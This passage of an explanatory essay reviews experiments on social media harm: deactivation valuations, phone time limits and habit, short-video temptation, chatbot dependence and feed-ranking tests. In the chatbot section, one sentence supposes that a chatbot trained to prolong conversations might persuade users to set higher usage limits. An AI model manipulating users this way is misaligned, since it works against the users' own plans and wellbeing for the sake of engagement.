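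An evaluator could test for overestimation by paying some students to quit on their own for a few weeks and then asking for their valuations again. If the price of quitting alone fell sharply while the price of everyone quitting stayed the same, a false belief would explain much of the trap. Telling people how little others minded quitting might then help some of them quit without a ban.

### Would students really pay?

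The researchers told students that a large-scale deactivation of TikTok or Instagram would take place if more than two-thirds of the students at their university signed up. No university reached that level, so the deactivation never happened. On average, only 7 percent of undergraduates at these universities belonged to the survey company's panel. The study's registry entry (Bursztyn, 2025) describes the design as a "hypothetical-valuation survey", with a lottery to choose students who would actually leave the platform individually.

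The students seem to have taken the possibility more seriously than it deserved. Those in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching two-thirds at 45 percent on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value Instagram's existence more highly. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that their wording came close to deception. Still, the third valuation, which reverses the verdict, is less reliable than the first. It rested on an offer that nobody received, while some students would receive the offer behind the first.

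The researchers tested whether the questions themselves produced the negative figures by asking other students about navigation apps such as Google Maps. A person without a maps app isn't excluded from much, so the trap should largely disappear. It did, as students put a positive value both on having maps themselves and on maps existing for everyone. But the second value was still lower than the first, so some of the drop for social media may come from something other than exclusion, such as a dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at their phones. The drop was significantly larger for Instagram than for maps, which suggests that exclusion explains at least part of the Instagram drop.

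Different ranges of possible answers could also have exaggerated the contrast. Students could give negative values only for deactivating everyone's accounts, because anyone who wants to quit on their own can do so for free. To check this, the researchers assumed that every student who would quit on their own for nothing would actually have paid $210 to do so. Even under this extreme assumption, the average value of keeping access was positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

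A student might also vote to switch off TikTok because they think their classmates waste too much time on it. To discourage this, the researchers said they would pay the other students just enough to make up for losing their accounts. That payment wouldn't satisfy a student who thinks their classmates misjudge what is good for them. Fewer than 1 percent of students mentioned helping others in their written answers, but the question was about how they would feel if only they left, so they had little reason to mention their classmates' interests.

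The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay to have it switched off, compared with 46 percent of Instagram users. The median Instagram user would have wanted about $10 to accept losing the platform, so Instagram's negative average comes from a minority with strong feelings. But when asked whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, only 33 percent of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57 percent of Instagram users. Four weeks without TikTok on campus is different from a world that never has it, but a reversal this large is a reason not to rely heavily on either set of answers.

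The sample was also narrow, with 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, about 70 percent of them women, surveyed during the summer break. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users had agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 percent would still have preferred a world without Instagram. Weighting those who agreed and those who refused by group size puts the figure at about 47 percent, so the preference was still common.

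### Making it worse to stay away

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that a trap also lets a company gain users without improving its product, by making life worse for people who don't use it. For example, TikTok stops people without accounts from seeing comments on videos, and X stops them from reading full threads.

Suppose that, compared with a world where an app doesn't exist, using it is worth −$10 a month to someone, and not using it while friends do is worth −$5. This person stays away. The company then hides more content from non-users, which lowers the value of not using the app to −$20. The person now joins, because −$10 is better than −$20, and would have to be paid at least $10 a month to leave. Researchers who measure consumer surplus in the usual way will record a $10 monthly benefit, even though the person is $5 a month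 worse off than before.

An evaluator who knows only how much money users would demand to quit the app can't tell this change from a real improvement. The evaluator would also need to ask people who don't use the app how the change affected them, and ask users how much they would pay to have it reversed for everyone.

Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organizes group breaks from social media, which gives them a business interest in the idea of a trap. They disclose this in the 2026 paper.

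### Removing a platform from a whole group

The best way to measure a platform's effect on a whole community would be to randomly assign entire schools or campuses to keep it or lose it. Facebook's early rollout was similar, because it opened to one group of American colleges after another in 2004 and 2005. In a 2022 study, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students whose colleges had Facebook with students whose colleges did not have it yet, and found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

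This is about 40 percent larger than the benefit of quitting Facebook in 2020 while others stayed on it, as one would expect if other people's use also does harm. But the comparison is loose, because the students were younger than most participants in the 2020 experiment, and the Facebook they used had no news feed and less than a hundredth of the users it later had.

In December 2025, Australia attempted a collective removal on a national scale when it began enforcing a law that bars children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms. These experiments studied only adults, so the law could add evidence about children. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the ban in their 2026 paper as an example of a policy, but they give no results on how it has affected children's well-being, so it doesn't yet support either side.

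The ban's effects will be difficult to measure because it applied to every child under 16 at once. A researcher could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, but the older group also lost contact with younger friends on the platforms. If both groups benefited from having fewer people online, the comparison would not show that benefit. Comparing Australian children with children in New Zealand before and after the ban would avoid this problem, if nothing else changed differently in the two countries. In either case, researchers would have to check how many children had stopped using the platforms and what they did instead.

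They could also ask children two questions modeled on the student survey, first whether they would want their account back if nobody else their age got one, and then whether they would want everyone their age to get their accounts back. If many answered yes to the first and no to the second, that would be evidence of a trap among children. If most answered yes to both, the ban would have taken away something they valued, though they might still be wrong about how having an account affected them.

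## Measuring use that people would have limited in advance

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measures how much of their use people would have ruled out in advance. Paying people to quit for four weeks can't show whether they would rather use the app less, because it values all of their use at once. The paper treats addiction as a combination of self-control problems and habit formation. A person has a self-control problem if they use more of something than they would have chosen in advance, and use is habit-forming if using more now makes the person want more later. Habit formation alone needn't hurt anyone, since people also acquire tastes they are glad to have. But when someone also has a self-control problem, using more than they planned tonight makes it harder to stop next week.

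Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, point out that a full account of self-control needs three quantities: how much people want to do something in future, how much they expect to do it, and how much they actually do it. Suppose a user wants to scroll for 30 minutes a night, expects to scroll for 45 and scrolls for 60. The user foresees only 15 of the 30 unwanted minutes. A commitment device, a tool for restricting one's own later choices, will appeal to this user only because of those 15 minutes.

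### Paying people to use less

Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads in the spring of 2020, and their main results cover 1,933 of them. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

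A randomly chosen quarter of the participants learned that, starting in three weeks, they would earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps. The payments lasted three weeks.

| Period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before payments began | −5 minutes |
| Three weeks of payments | −56 minutes |
| First three weeks after payments ended | −19 minutes |
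| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

The last two rows are the evidence of habit formation. Participants predicted these lasting effects quite accurately but hardly acted on this knowledge. Someone who expects a bonus and knows that use is habit-forming should cut down early to make the paid weeks easier. In the researchers' model, fully forward-looking people would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day while they waited, but participants cut about 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period.

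"Habit" here means only that the effect lasted. Some people may have found that they preferred using the apps less, and others may have let online friendships lapse. The effect also may not appear on every platform. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment in which people paid to stay off Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, for four weeks showed no significant change in use afterward.

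### Letting people limit themselves

Allcott and colleagues also gave a random 60 percent of participants a way to set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could "snooze" the limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes before continuing, and some couldn't snooze it at all.

The researchers didn't pay anyone to set a limit, but 89 percent of people with the tool at some point set one below their earlier use on at least some days, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks. Over twelve weeks, having the tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. If people had stuck to their limits, use across all apps would have fallen by 53 minutes a day, but they often hit snooze. About 12 of the 22 minutes moved to other apps on the same phone.

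Partway through the study, people with the tool chose between keeping it for three more weeks and losing it for various sums of money. On average, they were willing to turn down $4.20 to keep it. About 42 percent wouldn't turn down any money, while 20 percent would turn down more than $10.

People with limits reported fewer signs of phone addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone longer than they intended. Their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The bonus raised well-being by 0.09, mainly through better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

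### From 22 minutes to 31 percent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the use they studied, about twice the reduction that limits produced. The calculation goes as follows:

1. **Response to price.** A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day. If people respond in proportion, cutting a full hour would take $2.50 ÷ (56/60), or about $2.68 an hour.
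2. **Temptation.** Limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. A payment of $2.68 × (24.3/60), or about $1.09 an hour, would have done the same. Temptation therefore makes an hour of use seem worth $1.09 more in the moment than it did in advance.
3. **Habit.** The fading effect of the bonus implies that one extra minute a day, kept up indefinitely, builds a habit that adds about 0.49 minutes. Those 0.49 minutes strengthen the habit further, and so on. The total effect of temptation is 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day.
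4. **Share of use.** 48 ÷ 153 is about 31 percent.

The calculation assumes that limits removed all temptation. This probably makes the estimate conservative, since people often snoozed the limits, and other ways of estimating temptation mostly gave higher figures, up to about $3 an hour. The calculation also assumes that demand is linear and that habits fade by the same proportion in each period.

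The most doubtful assumption is that limits weaken a habit in the same way that payments do. If they did, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits faded. The model's equations imply that the cut in use should have risen from 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks to about 41 in the last three. Instead, it had shrunk to 19 by the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension. People may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits, in which case the projected 31 percent could still be right. Or habits may respond differently to limits, in which case the true share could be much closer to the measured 16 percent. Twelve weeks of data don't yet support the higher figure.

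The effect of self-control problems also varies widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that it is below 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and above 100 minutes for 13 percent.

### What overuse costs

The same figures give a cost in dollars. Some of the 24 excess minutes are worth almost as much to the user as whatever they would have done instead. The worst of them fall short by $1.09 an hour, so the average loss is half of that:

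(24.3/60) hours × $1.09 ÷ 2 ≈ $0.22 per day  
$0.22 × 21 days = $4.62 per three weeks  
$4.62 × 52/3 ≈ $80 per year  
$80 × 254 million American users ≈ $20.3 billion per year

The $4.62 is reassuringly close to the $4.20 that participants gave up to keep the limits. But the calculation leaves out habit, because the experiment couldn't show whether people with weaker habits would eventually enjoy more peace of mind or miss their online friends. It also applies the behavior of volunteers at the start of a pandemic to the whole country, and it counts time in web browsers, which people use for many things besides social media.

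In the brief, Allcott and colleagues compare this loss with estimates that individual platforms give Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. The surplus is evidence against total harm, although estimates based on paying people to quit while others stay can overstate it when people fear being left out. The $20.3 billion is evidence of a shortfall, because users would be better off with a version that helped them stick to their plans. Allcott and colleagues say overuse doesn't imply that social media harms consumers overall. Neither figure is evidence about harmful direction, because neither comes from comparing a more heavily optimized feed with a less optimized one.

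Subtracting the loss from the surplus would be a mistake, because users who know that they overuse Facebook have presumably allowed for this in the amount they ask to be paid to leave. That amount leaves out only the overuse they don't foresee.

### Does wanting a limit show harm?

Carrera and colleagues give a good reason for caution. They offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in four weeks. 49 percent chose the conditional offer, which looks like a sign that they wanted pressure to exercise, since the condition could only cost them money. But 27 to 34 percent also accepted $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than a certain number of times, depending on the number. In a later summary, Carrera and colleagues reported that about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less, and wanting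 more self-control can't explain both choices.

Some members probably misjudged what the offers were worth. Others may have said yes to be polite, or trusted that researchers wouldn't offer them something useless. Even random errors inflate demand when few people really want a contract. If 5 percent want one and everyone chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time, the share who accept is:

(0.05 × 0.9) + (0.95 × 0.1) = 14 percent

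When Carrera and colleagues showed members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tended to overestimate future visits, fewer accepted contracts to go more often. This makes sense, because someone who expects to miss the target also expects to lose the $80. Those who took the 12-visit contract were worse off by an estimated $18.69 on average.

Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept limits for twelve weeks, whereas the gym members made a single choice about an unfamiliar contract. People who set tighter limits also scored higher on the addiction questions and were more eager to cut down. This is convincing evidence that many participants really wanted limits, but weaker support for the exact figure of $4.20. The offers ranged from −$1 to $20, so a careless answer could put the tool's value far above zero but only slightly below it.

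Both teams used a better measure, which is to ask what people would pay for an incentive. Someone who expects to visit the gym eight times should value an incentive of $1 per visit at about $8. If they would pay $10, the other $2 is what they would pay for the push to go more often. Errors in these valuations can go in either direction and tend to cancel out, unlike errors in a yes-or-no choice. With this method, Allcott and colleagues found that people perceived larger self-control problems than their use of limits suggested.

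Demand for limits can also be too low, because people who don't foresee their overuse have no reason to restrict it. The users with the worst problem may therefore never set a limit. In the phone study, people with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent, even though the researchers had reminded them of their recent use and rewarded accurate predictions. In the study's model, this means they underestimated temptation by about a quarter. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that offering commitment helps people who fully understand their self-control problem but may harm those who understand it only in part, because they may sign up, fail and pay the penalty. This is less of a danger with phone limits, which carry no fine.

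Participants' predictions of how much they would use the apps were off by only 6 minutes, so a false belief about their total use can't explain most of the 22 minutes that the limits removed. They may have been wrong about something else, such as how tired they would be. If they weren't, calling those minutes a loss means favoring their earlier plan over the choice they made in the moment, which is the long-run standard that Bernheim disputes. A reader who rejects that standard can accept all of the experiment's measurements and still deny that anyone lost $4.62.

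The way the researchers introduced the limits probably made a difference too. They asked people in surveys what limits they would like, then encouraged them to set those limits in the app. Only about 5 percent of the people who took the first survey had been using an app to limit their phone use. In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, Acland and Chow (2025) found that about 25 percent of players used the voluntary limits offered in an online game. The guidance may have helped people do something they had long wanted to do, or it may have given them the idea. Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had less effect without it. Researchers could measure how much the guidance contributes by assigning it randomly, especially if they also checked whether unguided users later asked for limits.

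Setting a time limit can also increase use. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, from the newsletter Techno Sapiens, describes experiments with short tasks in which people who set themselves a time limit spent longer than people without one, unless the limit was very low. Perhaps they treated the limit as an allowance. The twelve-week phone study found the opposite, and it is the better guide to daily life.

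### One-minute episodes

Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, studied a drama series of 80 one-minute episodes on an American mobile platform. After some free episodes, viewers unlocked each one with tokens. A $4.99 pack covered about 8 episodes, at 62 cents each, while a $29.99 pack covered about 82, at 37 cents each, so someone who planned to watch the whole series should have bought the larger pack. Bao therefore inferred from each purchase how much the viewer planned to watch. On average, paying viewers planned to watch 28 minutes and watched 51, or 82 percent more.

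Bao's explanation is that temptation makes only the next few minutes of video more appealing. Suppose each minute of video is worth 2 cents less to a viewer than going to bed, but temptation adds 5 cents to each of the next 6 minutes. A one-minute clip then seems worth 3 cents more than going to bed, so the viewer watches it and faces the same choice again a minute later. A 20-minute film seems worth (6 × 5) − (20 × 2) = −10 cents, so the viewer goes to bed, but would stay up if the film were cut into one-minute clips.

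But a careful viewer might also buy a small pack, either to find out whether the series is any good or to ration their viewing. Bao rules out rationing by assuming that viewers don't foresee their temptation. To check whether viewers were just being careful, Bao (2026), in slides for *Just One More Clip*, calculated how much they would have saved by buying a $9.99 pack instead of a $4.99 one. Between episodes 40 and 70, they would have saved between 20 cents and $2.62 on average. At every other stage, the larger pack would have cost them more. So the evidence of error is limited to a fairly small number of purchases late in the series, and buying small packs early on was often sensible.

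The estimate of total harm also changed with the model. The average user gained 21 cents from the series in the 2025 version but lost 25 cents in the 2026 slides, where the model includes viewers learning whether they like the series. The evidence for a shortfall is more consistent, since in both versions removing the smallest pack or imposing a default time limit would leave users better off.

Bao also extended the estimates to TikTok and calculated a loss of $10.2 billion a month. That is about $122 billion a year, six times the figure that Allcott and colleagues calculated for all social media. Bao assumes that people scrolling a free feed are tempted in the same way as viewers of a paid drama, and calls the calculation a "fun exercise" in the slides.

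How far ahead temptation reaches matters for the design of limits. *SwitchTube* (2026), on a tool for restricting YouTube, describes how hard it is to choose the right strictness, since a limit that is easy to override may not hold anyone back. A waiting period is a compromise. Someone who has to wait is deciding about videos some minutes away, which may no longer tempt them. In the newest abstract, which Marginal Revolution posted as *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), Bao estimates that temptation reaches 11.2 minutes ahead on average. If the same were true of phone apps, a two-minute wait would be too short for many people, and a 20-minute wait would be long enough for most.

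### Running the design on a chatbot

Recent experiments have tried parts of this design on chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users and found 2,895 who met its criteria and would give up AI for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked the sites. People who abstained became less lonely and socialized more. The experiment tests for total harm, but it could also measure habit if researchers kept recording use after the payments stopped.

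*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) directly tested whether using a companion chatbot becomes a habit. Participants spent three weeks using either a companion chatbot or word games as a daily task. Four weeks later, 14 people said they had kept using the chatbot after the study, and 40 said they had kept playing the word games. The chatbot was therefore no more habit-forming than the games, at least for people assigned to it. People who seek out a companion might react differently.

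Questionnaires are a poor substitute for such tests. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing scales of AI dependence don't match young adults' own reports of whether they depend on AI.

A full version of the experiment would pay some chatbot users to cut down for a few weeks, offer others optional limits, and ask everyone to predict their use. Total minutes would be a bad target, because an hour with a chatbot may be work the user is glad to have finished. Users could instead set limits for particular purposes or times, such as no companionship chats after midnight. To check whether people choose limits at random or out of politeness, the researchers could borrow from the gym study and also offer some people a reward for using the chatbot *more*. If the same people accepted both offers, their demand for limits would be weak evidence that they wanted to use the chatbot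 less.

Limits could also help with the question of harmful direction. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that are merely engaging, which make people want to allow themselves more time in future, from addictive ones, which make them want to restrict it. Suppose a company randomly assigns its users to the current chatbot or to one of two updates, and after a month asks everyone to set a limit for the following week (the numbers are invented):

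| Version | Actual minutes per day | Limit chosen for next week |
|---|---|---|
| Current chatbot | 40 | 40 |
| Update A | 50 | 50 |
| Update B | 50 | 35 |

An A/B test of engagement would rate the two updates equally. The limits suggest that users welcome the extra time with update A but not with update B. The company should collect these limits on a separate page, because a chatbot trained to prolong conversations might persuade users to set higher limits.

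## Testing the ranking algorithm apart from the product

Deactivation experiments remove the ranking algorithm along with the rest of the product. Suppose a user values Facebook at $6 a month. The friends and groups might be worth $10, with the algorithm taking away $4, or $2, with the algorithm adding $4. Leaving costs the user $6 either way, so these experiments can't show whether the algorithm helps or harms the user.

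The simplest way to test the algorithm separately is to change the rule that selects posts. Facebook, Instagram and X can show a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, and researchers can randomly assign some users to it. To try a rule that the company doesn't offer, they can write a browser extension, a small program that rearranges the page before the user sees it. They can also leave the feed unchanged and ask people to rate the posts that each rule would have shown them.

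Some audits use no human participants. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses accounts operated by AI agents to compare X's two feeds. Such an audit can measure what the algorithm promotes, but not whether anyone is better off for seeing it. Another weakness is that an account's activity in one feed may change what X shows it in the other.

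A single feature such as autoplay can be tested the same way. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video app where a video starts as soon as the user opens the app and replays until the user swipes. An evaluator could require a random group of users to tap before each video, then let everyone try both versions and choose one. Minutes played would be a poor outcome measure because an unattended phone can keep replaying the same video.

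### What Twitter's algorithm selected

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users to rate tweets from two feeds (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and reported what each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

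| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

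Engagement ranking gave participants political tweets they didn't want, and people often cite this study as proof that it does so in general. Across all topics, though, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological feed, and those choices made them feel happier as well as angrier. The chronological feed is also a weak baseline, because it doesn't select tweets for quality.

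Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. That people liked it better is not independent evidence in its favor, because their own ratings had selected the tweets.

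As a side effect, the feed showed fewer tweets from the other political side, which accounts for almost all of the reduction in partisanship. It contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side as before. On politics, this experiment found considered answers more biased than quick clicks, contrary to what some researchers expect.

The side effect may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties by favoring tweets without hostility, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and people didn't see more from their own side. The researchers also had only twenty tweets to choose from, about half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. A feed full of agreeable politics might also be bad for a democracy without being bad for the person reading it.

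### Switching feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X

Rating twenty tweets in a survey isn't much like using a feed for months. The largest experiments that actually switched people's feeds ran on Facebook and Instagram from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and academic researchers designed them in partnership with Meta. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants who kept the algorithm spent 73 percent more time on the platform than the average monthly user, while those with a chronological feed spent 37 percent more. The switch therefore cut their time by about a fifth:

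1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79

People with the chronological feed moved some of their time to other platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

On Facebook, the chronological feed had 43 percent fewer uncivil posts than the ranked feed but 68.8 percent more content from untrustworthy sources. It had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes or knowledge over three months. The researchers were studying politics, so these results provide little evidence about whether users' lives went better.

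*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that tested switching the algorithm both on and off. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching some of them to the algorithmic feed.

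| Change in standard deviations | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effects of switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who tried the algorithm began following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so people who had used the algorithm for years could switch it off and still see the accounts it had introduced them to. Participants had also chosen their original feeds, so those who started with the algorithm may have differed from those who started without it in ways the researchers didn't measure.

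This is a problem for every study that uses a chronological feed as its baseline, including the 2020 experiments. Such a study measures the algorithm's current effect but not the changes the algorithm has already caused.

The well-being results also allow for more harm than "not significant" suggests. The published p-values imply that switching the algorithm on could plausibly have done anything from improving well-being by 0.04 standard deviations to worsening it by 0.10. Leaving Facebook altogether improved people's emotional state by 0.06, so the experiment can't rule out harm of that size, though the comparison is rough because the Facebook study asked different questions. The estimate for switching the algorithm off is more precise and leaves room for a benefit of only about 0.03.

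Even the finding that the algorithm is more engaging may depend on timing. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a simulated switch to a chronological feed increases engagement in about a third of the months.

### Five other ways to rank a feed

A chronological feed is only one alternative, and showing a shortfall requires just one feasible alternative that is better. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new ranking rules in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They gave a browser extension to 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, and randomly assigned each person to the normal feeds or to one of the new rules for up to six months around the 2024 US election.

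Two of the rules moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these two also moved down insults and outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. The fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and the fifth added news from reliable outlets.

On average, the new rules slightly reduced affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other), by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038). The versions with added news and challenged stereotypes caused most of that decline. The experiment didn't find a feed that was better for its users, although some of the feeds may be a little better for society.

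Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit but, more surprisingly, rose by 0.32 minutes (about 19 seconds) on X. If X's algorithm had already been maximizing time on the site, rearranging its choices should not have increased that time. This matters for claims of shortfall because companies often argue that a better feed would reduce use too much.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so the true effects of these rules could be larger. Stray and colleagues also changed the feed only for scattered individuals, so the study couldn't measure how people would adapt their posts if a whole platform adopted a new rule.

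### Why less use proves neither benefit nor harm

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*) reports an experiment that used an extension to hide posts instead of reordering them. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users. These users spent less time on the three platforms, saw fewer ads and wrote posts that were less toxic. They also moved to platforms that the extension didn't cover.

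The drop in use is consistent with both benefit and harm to users. They saw less abuse and spent less time online, which could be a benefit, but a company could argue that they were harmed because they left when the extension removed something they wanted to read.

In the model of a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side, the same drop in session length can leave the user better or worse off. In the earlier case, an average session lasts 14 items and is worth 16 to the user. If hiding toxic posts cuts the session to 11 items, it is worth 19 if the user would have read the three removed items on impulse, but 10 if the user was truly interested in them.

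In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found that toxic content makes people curious, but that finding also leaves open whether they are better off seeing it. Someone who opens a nasty argument about a local school may be glad to know what is going on or may wish they had never looked. Where people went also matters, because a user who left Twitter for an equally hostile site gained nothing from the filter.

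Researchers could run a better test by asking participants, after six weeks, what they would pay to keep the filter or have it removed, because by then they would know what the feed was like with and without it. The researchers could also ask what participants thought the filter was hiding, since someone who believed it was hiding their friends' posts would be valuing something the filter doesn't do.

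### When the system learns from the test

All of these designs treat the algorithm as fixed while researchers measure it, but it changed during the 2020 Facebook experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its standard feed, which was the experiment's control condition, around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud.

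The experiment found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the standard feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 percent during the period when the emergency changes may have been active. They conclude that the changes may account for a considerable part of the experiment's result. The dates and definitions don't match exactly, so nobody can say how much of the result the changes explain. Unlike the academics, who had registered their plans for the experiment in advance, platforms don't register changes to their algorithms.

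In the Meta case, people changed the algorithm, but a ranking algorithm can also change by itself. Luo and colleagues found this when a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users tried to get people to go to bed. In the spring of 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the app gave these videos a small boost in the rankings between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of its users. The boost stopped for each user after one reminder.

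The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group. The boost raised the share who received a reminder from about 2 percent to 18 percent. Late-night use increased by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign retrained the recommender, which had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The reminders supplied that information, and the app then recommended more entertainment of the same kind. In the following weeks, the share of recommendations for games rose by 3.9 percent and the share for books fell by 2.4 percent. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted feed didn't include, stayed the same.

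By these numbers, one clip of less than 30 seconds nearly doubled late-night use among people who saw it because of the boost, which is hard to believe. Games also gained more than celebrity entertainment, although the campaign had promoted the celebrities. Habit could be part of the explanation, since people who stayed up later that week may have kept doing so, and the app may then have adjusted to what they watched at night. Either way, the effect that the experiment measured included the recommender's response.

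The extra use does not by itself show that people were harmed. The researchers describe the change as a better match between videos and viewers' tastes, while the campaign's stated purpose was to reduce unhealthy late-night use. To assess harm, an evaluator would want to ask the users how they slept.

An evaluator who expects this kind of adaptation should keep measuring after the intervention ends. A company could also train a separate copy of the recommender on each group's data, so that the treated group's behavior doesn't affect the control group's feed. Outside researchers can't do this, and when their extension rearranges a feed, the platform still records what people click on and may adjust what it sends next.

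### Ratings or behavior as the standard

If time spent can't settle which feed is better, users' ratings are the obvious substitute, but they have weaknesses too. For one, people may answer as the reader they would like to be. In a survey, they can say yes to a long article about pensions without having to read it. Adding reliable news to people's feeds worsened the experiences users reported to Stray and colleagues more than any other change did, although many people would probably approve of the idea.

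Another weakness is that few people answer. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, even though their participants had agreed to take part. A platform that puts a question in the feed will usually get a lower response rate. Suppose 8,000 users are glad they saw a post and 2,000 regret it. If 1 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second respond, the company gets 80 answers of each kind and concludes that half its users are unhappy.

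This bias matters less when researchers compare two randomly assigned feeds, because it can cancel out. It won't cancel out if one feed makes people angrier and angry people are more likely to respond.

Ratings of single posts also don't measure the combined effect of many posts. A person might want to see each of sixty clips but not want to spend an hour watching them. A feed ranked by such ratings could therefore keep people up as late as one ranked by clicks.

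Behavioral data avoids some of these problems because nearly everyone leaves a record, and it can show what the survey missed, such as people scrolling past the pensions article. But a click may be impulsive, and the company designs the screen where people click. The most useful evidence would combine ratings and behavior. Researchers could build one feed from ratings and another from engagement, give people a few weeks with each, and then ask them which they want to keep, asking some at noon and others at midnight. If nearly everyone in both groups chose the same feed, it would matter much less whether ratings or clicks were the better standard.

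### The verdict against Meta and Google

Courts have begun to judge the design of these products without waiting for such experiments. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the case of K.G.M., a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. It was the first American lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a jury. Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that the jurors found Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers. They set damages at $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google. TikTok and Snap had also been defendants but settled.

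Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The jury had to decide whether the companies had been negligent and whether their negligence was a substantial cause of harm to K.G.M.

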